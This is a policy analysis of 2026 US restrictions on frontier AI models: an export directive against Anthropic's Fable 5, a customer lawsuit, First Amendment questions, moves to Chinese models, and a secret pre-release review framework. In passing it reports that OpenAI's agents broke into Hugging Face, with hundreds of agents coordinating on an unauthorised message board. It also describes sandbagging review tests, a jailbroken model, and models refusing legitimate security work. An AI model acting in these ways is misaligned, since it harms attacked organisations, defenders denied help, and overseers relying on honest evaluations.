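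If the bill became law, it would largely solve the department's problem with remote access, though officials would still have to show that a model is an item subject to the rules. The department could also clarify its position without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use an existing holding category, 0Y521, to publish a temporary control with technical parameters for the models that concern it. That would treat all developers alike and let them know which models are covered, but it would not make remote use an export.

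### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company and Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive (Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion had built its platform with Fable 5 and employed developers who worked remotely from Canada. It also planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

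According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, and interfered with its contractual right to use Fable 5. It also argued that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. The claim that officials had exceeded their powers was especially important because Legion could not rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which mostly does not apply to export controls. Courts can still stop officials who act without legal authority, but they generally require a clear violation.

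In its complaint, Legion also answered an obvious defence, that Anthropic had chosen to shut the models down for everyone. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quoted the answer: "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion’s access". This was convincing for the Canadian developers, whom the directive covered, but less so for Legion's American staff, who lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users in time.

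Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion had dropped the case by the end of July, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, a lawyer at the firm, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

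The case is over, and there is no sign that a judge ruled on the directive or on whether lifting it had made the case moot. The government would have had a good argument for mootness, since Legion could use Fable 5 again and the order it had asked the court to cancel no longer existed. But a defendant normally can't escape a lawsuit just by stopping the conduct for now. The government would have had to show that it was unlikely to reimpose the controls, and Lutnick had expressly kept that option. Courts also sometimes hear a case about a restriction that ended too soon to be litigated, if it is likely to recur against the same party, and the directive lasted only 18 days. Legion could have made these arguments, but it had little commercial reason to pay for a lawsuit over a model it could use again.

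Anthropic, the more obvious plaintiff, did not sue over the directive in June. It was still negotiating, and a lawsuit might have delayed the return of its models. A future shutdown could easily end the same way, with the companies that have the best legal claims settling before a judge rules.

### The First Amendment argument

Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which the Berman Amendment protects from some economic restrictions. The amendment limits the president's emergency powers over foreign commerce. It applies to sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such limit. The argument would be more useful if the administration turned to sanctions.

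The administration might have reason to do that, because the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services and so deal with remote access more directly than export controls do. But sanctions have no equivalent of an is-informed letter, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, they are an even weaker basis for the June directive because of the Berman Amendment.

The constitutional argument applies whichever statute officials use. The First Amendment protects a right to receive information as well as to publish it, and a model's answers are mostly text that people read. A rule that requires a company to get official permission before providing that text somewhat resembles a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before speech occurs, which courts treat with great suspicion. In the 2000 case Junger v. Daley, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects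 source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not decide whether the export rules in that case were valid.

Model weights are a harder case because they are billions of numbers that no person can read as a message. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The usual protections against prior restraint are clear standards, a quick decision and prompt access to a court. The June directive had none of these, and the senators asked about all three.

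The government would argue that it was restricting the model's capabilities rather than speech. Working attack code can be used to break into a computer, whatever ideas it also expresses, so a court would probably give officials considerable room to restrict it. The argument is less convincing for Fable 5's answers about history or medicine, which the directive also cut off. A First Amendment claim would therefore be more likely to succeed if it argued that the directive was too broad than if it argued that the government could not restrict access at all.

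### Requests backed by the threat of controls

In their seventh question, the senators asked about the legal basis for informal demands on companies. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is the obvious example. According to the Center for American Progress, Altman announced the limited release as "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch.

Officials need no special authority to make a request, and a company can agree to it for its own reasons. Requests become legally difficult when they carry a threat. Kessler came close to making such a threat in July, when a member of the House asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, he replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that bypasses the executive order's process, and that the industry now knows this. His answer is hard to reconcile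 with the order, which disclaims any licensing requirement, and with the White House's claim that release decisions are entirely up to the companies.

A threat to use a lawful power is often lawful, and prosecutors and regulators regularly make such threats in negotiations. The answer to the senators' seventh question therefore depends partly on the answer to their second. If export law covers remote access to a model, officials can probably warn a company that they may enforce the law and negotiate changes. If the law doesn't cover remote access, they are threatening an action it does not allow.

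The First Amendment adds a separate limit. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use threats against private companies to punish or suppress speech they dislike. A demand to change what a model says about politics would conflict with that rule, but a request to delay a model's release for hacking tests probably would not, unless the company could show the tests were a pretext for suppressing speech or punishing the company for it.

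Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the nearest recent test of such a claim, though it concerns military purchasing. In August, Judge Lin ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, however, in a case involving a different rule, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington found that national security concerns justified excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider in October, arguing that the decision exposed companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Legion had also filed its suit in Washington, so any appeal would have gone to the same court.

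Proving pressure is harder for a customer than for the company that received the request. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a case about government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused their posts to be removed. Customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would have better evidence of the government's role, because OpenAI said publicly that it limited the preview at the government's request, but they would still have to show that the request amounted to coercion. Legion had an easier case because it could cite a formal order.

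Informal requests also leave less for a court to review. A lawsuit under the Administrative Procedure Act must generally challenge a final decision with legal consequences, and a phone call asking a company to wait usually isn't one. The Federal Records Act still requires agencies to document their decisions and important dealings, even when they issue no formal order. But those records may not be public, because companies can ask the government to withhold confidential business information and the export control statute has its own secrecy rules.

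The legal status of Anthropic's June commitments is also unclear. BIS can attach conditions to an export licence, and a company that breaks them faces penalties. But Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement after Anthropic made its commitments, rather than granting a licence. If Anthropic broke a commitment, the department's obvious response would be another is-informed letter, which would again depend on the untested claim that using a model is an export.

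Because the August framework is secret, it is even harder to tell a request from a requirement. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who may see the framework, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the administration can limit foreign access by agreement and may never have to defend its reading of export law in court.

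## Whether sudden restrictions push customers to Chinese models

A customer who loses an American model overnight has the same problem whether or not the government had the legal power to restrict it. The five senators' main economic claim was that customers would respond by turning to Chinese models, and in their ninth question they asked for the administration's view on this. Their argument has four steps:

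1. The government suddenly restricts an American model.
2. Customers expect it to happen again.
3. They protect themselves by lining up other models.
4. Chinese developers win much of that business.

The government restricted a model in June, and there is some evidence that businesses took the risk of another shutdown seriously. It is much harder to show that Chinese developers gained customers as a result, because their low prices were already attracting companies.

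### Customers outside the United States

The shutdown came at an awkward time for the administration's export policy. In July 2025 Trump created the American AI exports programme, which bundles infrastructure, software tools and models into packages for allies. Companies in the programme get faster export licence reviews and help with credit. Applications were due on June 30, 2026, the day Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models.

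An industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* said foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. Dean Ball, a former White House official, said the strategy behind the programme no longer mattered to the people making decisions.

These were predictions by Americans, some of whom had a commercial interest in fewer controls. Lawyers' advice to buyers is somewhat better evidence. Around the end of June, the law firm HSF Kramer questioned whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American AI that might suddenly become unavailable, and told companies to review their supplier contracts and contingency plans. Clients don't always take such advice, but it means the risk of a shutdown had become an ordinary business concern within weeks.

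In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, published in an Indian policy newsletter, Reddy wrote that government control over who gets frontier models adds to the debate about AI sovereignty, roughly the question of how far a country should depend on other countries' AI. There is less evidence of what allied governments did. If the Commerce Department disclosed which companies applied to the exports programme and which countries bought the packages, outsiders could check whether interest fell after June.

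Customers who wanted a backup model also had American options. Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout the shutdown, and OpenAI and Google sold competing ones. A customer who blamed the shutdown on Anthropic's bad relationship with the administration could have added OpenAI as a second supplier. That choice looked less safe two weeks later, when officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

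A customer who distrusts Washington in general needs a model that Washington cannot withdraw, and open-weight models meet that need. Fortune (2026) suggested that the shutdown, then four days old, could give a big boost to open-weight models, including those from Chinese labs. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, was already advertising this advantage when it wrote in the launch message for its new model that advanced AI should not "be withdrawn at any time" (quoted in Invezz, 2026).

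### Zhipu's share price

The senators' letter mentions an unnamed Chinese lab whose share price roughly doubled after the shutdown. The lab was almost certainly Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, which is on the Entity List and trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Zhipu's shares closed at HK$1,097 on Friday, June 12, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026), hours before Anthropic received the directive. On Monday they closed 32.8% higher, at HK$1,457, the South China Morning Post reported.

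*Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) reports that Zhipu's shares peaked at HK$2,980 on June 22, after rising as much as 42% in one morning. That implies a previous close of about HK$2,100, nearly twice the June 12 price, so the senators' figure was right.

But the gain in Zhipu's shares had vanished by the time the senators used it. The shares were back at HK$1,107 on July 17 (孙, *智谱股价大跌28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿*, 2026). They traded at HK$908 on the morning of August 3, the day of the letter, 17% below the June 12 close. The Hong Kong newspaper 香港商報 attributed the fall to lower valuations for AI companies worldwide, the release of more Zhipu shares onto the market and new models from Chinese competitors (*智譜港股早盤跌超10% 市值較歷史高點蒸發逾七成*, 2026).

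The rise had several causes too. Zhipu announced the full release of its new model, GLM-5.2, on Saturday, June 13, so Monday was investors' first chance to react to both the model and the shutdown. Quartz (2026) reported that Wall Street banks were also raising their bets on Chinese AI developers. The shares had fallen 45% from their May peak, so part of the jump may have been a rebound. Very few shares were available to buy, which tends to exaggerate price movements. FT中文网's *From scarcity to execution* put the number of freely tradable shares at about 11.74 million, with another 25.68 million due to become available on July 8.

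Shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, had also lost about half their value in the previous two weeks. Yet on the morning of June 15, when Zhipu was up 34%, MiniMax was down 1%, according to *大模型概念港股异动 Anthropic退场智谱接棒* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. If investors had expected customers to leave American models for Chinese ones in general, MiniMax should have gained as well. The obvious difference is GLM-5.2, Zhipu's new coding model, though the shutdown may have made a good coding model look more valuable than it would have a week earlier.

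Investors reacting to the shutdown may not have had American customers in mind. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *智谱一度飙升48%！海外顶尖模型遭出口管制，AI国产替代逻辑再被引爆* (2026), expected Chinese companies that had relied on foreign models to switch to domestic ones. That would help Zhipu grow, but the senators were warning about the loss of customers in the United States and allied countries.

Zhipu did get one lasting benefit from its temporarily higher share price. In July it raised about HK$31.4 billion, or US$4 billion, by selling new shares, according to its law firm, Linklaters (2026). The shares sold for HK$1,588 each, 45% above the June 12 close, so at the old price Zhipu would have had to issue 45% more shares to raise the same amount. It planned to spend the money on research, computing power and expansion. Nobody can say how much of the 45% premium came from the shutdown.

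### The model that Hugging Face used

The senators' other example also involves Zhipu. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security team had to work through more than 17,000 log entries the models left behind. The team first tried leading American models. In a July 16 account that The Stack quoted, Hugging Face said that the analysis required submitting real attack commands and that the American companies' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the attack data, and the login credentials it referred to, inside the company.

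Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work. Fable 5 had been back on the market since July 1, and the Commerce Department had never restricted Opus. Both models were therefore available but refused too much of the work.

The senators suggested that American labs were overcorrecting under government pressure. That explanation is especially weak for Opus, because the June directive did not cover it. Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier, and Anthropic could test the explanation for that model by running Hugging Face's requests through the safeguards it had on June 9. If those safeguards would also have blocked the requests, the directive did not cause the refusals.

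Public rules might still help a little. A company that knows which safeguards will satisfy officials has less reason to add extra ones just in case. But officials could publish a strict standard, and security teams would then get the same refusals under more predictable rules.

The episode is a better argument for American open-weight models. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run privately and that would examine malicious code, and an American model that did both would have worked just as well. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". His company's business depends on open models, but his practical point is hard to dispute.

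David Sacks went further than the senators, writing on X that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He mentioned that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Sacks had defended the June directive, but by the standard he set in July, officials should probably have left Fable 5 alone, because the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests.

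### Why American companies use Chinese models

American companies were using Chinese models well before June 12. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In March 2026 a commission that advises Congress on China reported that cheap Chinese models dominated worldwide usage rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to The News. In April two House committee chairmen opened an investigation into Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, for building products on Chinese models.

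The chairmen added DoorDash in July and published their findings on November 20. In their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they concluded that companies adopt Chinese models because the models are cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model offered the price and performance the market wanted. As Republicans, the chairmen had little reason to blame a Republican administration for driving customers away. Still, their explanation fits the timing, since two of the three companies were using these models before any shutdown.

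IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and that Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. A Chinese lab can therefore gain many users without gaining revenue, and spending figures won't show most of the shift to Chinese models.

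Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the two explanations most directly. He told Gioino that the senators had missed much of what makes Chinese models attractive, and that "cost and fine-tunability" drive adoption. Fine-tuning means training a downloaded model further for a particular job. But he agreed with the senators that the administration's "helter-skelter approach" made the problem worse.

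DoorDash's plans support Bresnick's ranking. Its leaders have said they will keep the most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to Chinese models, which are far cheaper. The senators had predicted almost the opposite, that customers would avoid using American models for critical work for fear of losing access to them. A company worried mainly about shutdowns would move its critical work off American models first.

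Price doesn't fully explain the demand for Chinese models, though. Zhipu raised its prices for developers by about 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and its overseas subscriptions cost nearly as much as Anthropic's coding product, according to 孙. Customers still used its models about five times as much as a year earlier. None of that growth can be due to the June shutdown, but quality and the ability to customise a model probably account for some of it.

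Customers who switch to Chinese models also risk sudden restrictions. The chairmen noted reports that Beijing had considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A company can keep running a model it has already downloaded, but Bresnick warned that it could "wake up one day" and find that it would get no more updates.

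### How far behind the Chinese models are

Customers give up less by switching to Chinese models when the gap in quality is small. In April Mahmood told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese frontier models were generally thought to be about seven months behind American ones. On December 3 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind, which helps explain why customers who want an open-weight backup often choose a Chinese one. The April and December figures come from different methods, so they don't prove that the gap halved.

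The gap in hacking ability is wider. In October, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The House chairmen cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had come out five months earlier.

These estimates give a rough idea of how long a restriction can last before customers without access lose the benefit of the American lead. If the best American models are three months ahead, that takes three months. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 18 days, about a fifth of that time, and OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days.

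The timing of a restriction matters too. In June, customers who lost Fable 5 could fall back on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Forlini cited a report that GLM-5.2 was about as good as those two, so a Chinese model offered these customers no clear improvement in quality. By mid-July, the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which 孙 ranked behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If officials had restricted both of those models that week, the best model open to the general public might have been a Chinese one that anyone could download.

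### The case that short restrictions cost little

Some people in the industry thought the damage would be small. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the Anthropic shutdown "could turn out to be a one-off", and that the advantages of joining the exports programme remained, though companies would need backup plans. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, defended the controls as part of an effort to balance innovation and national security.

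There is a good argument for this view. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months. If replacing an American model takes nearly as long, few companies will rebuild an important product because of an 18-day interruption, especially when the supplier's older models still work. A short delay could also prevent an attack on a bank or hospital that would do far more damage than the loss of some subscriptions. And because American models' lead over Chinese ones is longer in hacking than overall, officials have more room to limit that one ability than to withdraw a whole model.

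The argument that the shutdown was a one-off is weak because customers plan around the restrictions they expect, and Lutnick expressly kept the power to impose more. Within two weeks of the shutdown, officials had also asked OpenAI to limit a release. High switching costs keep existing customers in place, but they also mean that a company that builds a new product on a Chinese model will be slow to come back. Any losses would therefore show up first in new projects, months later, when few people would connect them to the June shutdown.

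Restricting American models also improves security less when attackers can use other models. The House chairmen cited breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

On current evidence, the June restrictions probably moved little business to Chinese developers, at least in the short run. Repeated shutdowns, or one lasting several months, could move much more. The senators' warning is therefore more convincing about the policy's possible future effects than about its effects by August.

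### Separating uncertainty from price

The two explanations lead to different predictions, and companies already hold much of the information needed to test them.

| What to look at | If fear of restrictions matters most | If price matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Which work moves to Chinese models | Critical work, where an interruption does the most damage | Routine, high-volume work, where costs add up |
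| Use of American open-weight models after June 12 | Rises too, since officials can't withdraw them after release | Rises only if they are as cheap |
| Effect of a price cut by an American developer | Few customers come back | Many customers come back |
| Former Fable 5 users compared with similar companies | Fable 5 users add more Chinese models | Both groups change by about the same amount |

The comparison in the last row would probably be the most informative. Suppose companies using Fable 5 gave 10% of their AI work to Chinese models before June 12 and 14% three months later, while similar companies that had never used Fable 5 went from 10% to 13%. GLM-5.2 and falling prices would have affected both groups, so the shutdown would account for about one percentage point of the increase. That would be an underestimate if news of the shutdown had also made the second group nervous enough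 to move work to Chinese models.

Share prices and download counts can't show whether customers switched to Chinese models. A company may download a model and never use it, or download it once and use it a million times. Weekly usage on a service like OpenRouter would be better evidence, particularly for Chinese models that had no new release or price change in June. But developers on such services can switch models easily, so they would probably react more strongly than a bank or an airline.

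Congress is well placed to collect better figures. The House investigators obtained internal records and written answers from three companies. They could ask those companies and others for monthly usage of each model from May to September, along with any internal discussion of the Anthropic shutdown. The Commerce Department could ask cloud providers similar questions, and it would need similar data to answer the senators' ninth question seriously.

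## Whether the review framework should be public

A company can plan for restrictions on American models only if it knows roughly when officials would impose them. The five senators gave the administration 30 days to explain this, a deadline that passed in early September 2026. None of the six officials is publicly known to have replied. Officials may have answered privately or briefed the senators' staff, but that wouldn't help the customers and developers who, the senators argue, need to know the rules.

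The framework, which officials finished by August 1, would probably answer several of the nine questions. Since then, advocacy groups and two more Democratic senators have tried to get it released, and a lawsuit has been filed for the same purpose. It was still unpublished in early December.

### The decision not to publish

Executive Order 14409 classifies the hacking tests but not the framework, which many observers expected to read. On August 3 a White House official told reporters that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the framework, so withholding it was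 within the order's terms.

The White House declined to comment to Axios. *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that it also did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. Officials had told the companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

On September 9, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the review framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, published the text. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. R Street's Adam Thierer had attacked the review as a licensing regime, while Public Citizen wanted binding standards. Both groups could still sign because, whether they want a weaker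 review or a stronger one, they need to know what the current one does.

The groups asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They accepted that there may be "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions" for confidentiality or national security. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* criticized the groups for not engaging with the security case for secrecy. That is a little unfair given their concession, though they did not say which portions they meant.

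### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act from Cairncross's office, Kratsios's office, the Treasury and BIS. Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". On September 1 the group sued all four in federal court in Washington and asked for a quick order, arguing that the information would be out of date after a few more model releases.

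The government soon handed over 132 pages from Kratsios's office, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had been part of the discussions. On September 15 the two sides filed a joint report that narrowed the request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE (the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities), the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes.

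On October 30 Cairncross's office answered for all four defendants and released nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials had refused despite the September agreement. An agreement about what to search for doesn't normally stop the government from claiming exemptions afterwards, however. The office listed 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

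| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 emails and letters to AI labs about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

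The list contained no terms for joining the clearinghouse.

The national security exemption is the government's strongest basis for withholding the framework, because judges rarely second-guess officials about it. But it covers only properly classified information, and in August a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, which the usual rules allow under certain conditions even after someone has requested a document. If so, they would have to explain why releasing it "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security" when they had already gone over it with company staff.

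The other grounds look weaker for the framework itself. The 2015 law protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, but officials wrote this document and showed it to companies. The privilege for internal deliberations covers advice given before a decision, so it should not cover a finished framework. A separate privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents. But in Center for Effective Government v. State Department (2013), a federal judge in Washington rejected that claim for an unclassified presidential directive that officials had circulated widely, and criticised governing by "secret law". Another judge would not have to follow that ruling, and it would matter much less if the framework is now classified.

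The government also said that it could not separate any part of the 60 pages for release. This is hard to believe of the seven-page framework, which presumably repeats some terms already published in the executive order. A judge can check such a claim by reading the disputed document privately. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

Even the list of withheld records suggests that officials were still approving individual customers in September. The earliest message about trusted partners dates from June 25, the day before OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5. The latest dates from September 17, well after officials had finished the framework. Bot Mutiny's summary of the list says the messages identified partners "cleared" for early access. Approving these partners is different from permitting a public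 release, which the White House denied doing in July, but it is more control than the word "voluntary" suggests.

Officials cited the May 24 draft order as the record of their legal authority for both programmes, although Trump did not sign the final order until nine days later. They could argue that they need no special authority for something companies join by choice, which is a fair defence as long as companies really can refuse.

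### Warren and Blumenthal's questions about industry influence

In early October two Democrats who had not signed the August letter, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, wrote to Bessent, Lutnick and other officials to ask whether the big AI companies had talked the administration out of stricter rules. Gold was the first to report their letter.

According to Li (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the senators said that Cairncross's office drafted a compulsory scheme in May, before the unsigned draft that would have allowed 90 days of government access. Under the May scheme, the government would have evaluated each frontier model for 60 days, a limited group of users would have tested it for another 75, and officials could have blocked a model that posed unacceptable risks. Citing press reports, the senators said that the scheme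 became voluntary and narrower after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. They said the review period then fell from 90 days to 30 after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI reportedly took their concerns to Trump.

The senators asked for:

- records of meetings and messages between companies and officials about the order, along with its successive drafts
- a 31-item questionnaire that Cairncross's office reportedly sent to the industry, and the companies' answers
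- whether officials had consulted independent testers, consumer groups, academics and operators of critical infrastructure
- which abilities and risks the government now tests for, which benchmarks it uses, and what it does when a model fails

They set a deadline of October 19. On September 28 they had also asked the Treasury to explain the secret testing arrangement and why the government had not announced an investigation of the companies involved after the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. No reply to either letter is publicly known.

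Companies had an obvious reason to object to a process that could take 135 days, and telling officials so is ordinary lobbying. The records would still be useful because outsiders could compare companies' private statements with their public ones. In June, for example, Anthropic's chief executive called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, weeks after the company had reportedly objected to a compulsory scheme. Anthropic may have disliked the details of that draft rather than the principle, and its answers to the questionnaire might show which.

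As the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, Warren has a right to export-control information, but that right would not cover most of this because the companies were lobbying on the executive order.

### What an attacker could learn

The administration has never made a detailed public case for keeping the framework secret. Its October letter came closest, but it gave legal grounds for withholding records without explaining how publication would cause harm. The Next Web supplied the best argument for secrecy, that sophisticated adversaries could learn from a published review what the government checks and what it misses. The strength of that argument depends on which part of the review officials would publish.

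There is a strong case for keeping the test items secret. A test of advanced hacking may include unpatched software flaws or methods the NSA itself uses, which an attacker could use directly. A high score brings a model under review, so a developer who knew the items could also avoid review by training its model to fail those particular tasks while keeping its general hacking ability intact.

But secrecy makes it harder to find out whether the tests are any good. Jake Taylor, the founding director of CAISI, argued in an August essay that the government should establish public, standardised testing tools, and that trusted, independent standards are worth the risk of disclosure. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) cites the essay. Taylor's argument seems right for general methods and for test items that officials no longer use, but it is less convincing for a live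 test built on classified techniques. Independent experts with security clearances could check such a test without publishing it.

Suppose the test has 100 tasks and the threshold for review is solving 60. An attacker who learns the threshold, but not the tasks, learns almost nothing about how to break into a computer, and he can already try any public model to see what it does. A foreign intelligence service might learn something about what the NSA considers dangerous, which is a reason for some caution. The threshold is more useful to a developer, who could slightly weaken a model that solves 62 tasks to avoid the review.

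But developers also have honest reasons to want the number, since a review can affect a launch date. Officials could meet much of that need without publishing the number. For example, they could announce an exemption for models no better at hacking than a named public model, or promise a private answer within a week to any developer that asks. The order already lets developers ask but sets no deadline for an answer.

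**The procedure** covers who decides, how long they have, what evidence a company can submit, how long it has to appeal and who hears the appeal. It is very hard to see how knowing any of this would help an attacker. Much of it is also public already, including that the director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

A framework could include sensitive details as well as procedures. In its report on the August 4 meeting, Axios wrote that models under review would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Publishing where those environments are and who has access could help spies. The names of trusted partners are also sensitive, because each partner holds an unreleased model that someone might try to steal. Officials could withhold names and locations and still publish how they choose partners and how an organisation can apply.

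Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It disclaims any interest in the classified benchmarks and thresholds and asks for the text, the terms, the participants and the process for granting access. Only the demand for participants' names raises a serious security objection, which is stronger for trusted partners than for the developers whose models the government reviews.

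Officials might have had another reason to wait, since companies were still discussing details on August 4 and an early text could have misled readers if it was about to change. That would have justified a delay of a few weeks, but it doesn't explain withholding the document in October.

### What secrecy costs

Critics most often complain that secrecy helps the companies that officials briefed. Tom Chavez, a founder of the startup studio super{set}, said in a sworn statement for Protect Democracy that "a secret regime structurally favors incumbents over new entrants", because young companies have no lobbyists and aren't invited to private meetings. Griff Bohm of Juniper Ventures, which invests in companies that test and certify AI systems, supports reviewing models before release. He said investors can put a price on burdensome rules if they know them, but "what cannot be priced is an unknowable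 regulatory regime". A startup selling safety tests also can't design them to match federal requirements it hasn't seen.

Both men have money at stake, and in the statements the memorandum quotes, neither says how much investment was lost because of the secrecy. The direct disadvantage to startups may be small for now. The review reportedly exempts open-weight models and leaves out many companies with less advanced systems, so most startups would have nothing to submit. The disadvantage would grow if a smaller company came close to the frontier and had to prepare for a review that its larger competitors had already read about.

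Companies that build products on other developers' models have a more immediate problem. Arthur Rothrock, the founder of Legion LegalTech, said his company could not tell whether a model it was considering had been through the review or might be suspended under criteria he couldn't read. He also did not know whether his competitors had early access, as about 100 organisations reportedly do, or how Legion could apply for it. A one-page notice explaining how to apply would solve the last problem without revealing any secrets.

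Secrecy could also defeat the purpose of a voluntary review if companies that officials did not brief stay out of it. This matters mainly for developers just below the largest companies, since the largest have seen the framework. Officials could mostly solve the problem by briefing any developer that asks, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. But a developer won't think to ask unless it knows that its model might qualify.

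An outside check on unequal treatment is harder to provide if the framework stays private. If officials gave one company's customers early access and refused another's, the rejected company might not know what rule the officials had applied, and a court would have little to review. Justin Hendrix, who runs the publication Tech Policy Press, said in his statement that it wanted to investigate whether access had favoured government insiders or benefactors, but could not because so little was public. He did not allege that it had. Protect Democracy argued that disclosure would settle the question. Publishing the framework alone would not, because it would show the rule but not how officials applied it. Outsiders would also need some record of the decisions, such as how many applicants officials accepted and rejected in each industry.

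Keeping the review framework secret also hurts safety researchers. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face break-in, and the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy pointed out that researchers working on this problem can't tell whether the government's review tests for it. OpenAI's detailed account of an actual attack also makes it harder to believe that describing a review process would be too dangerous.

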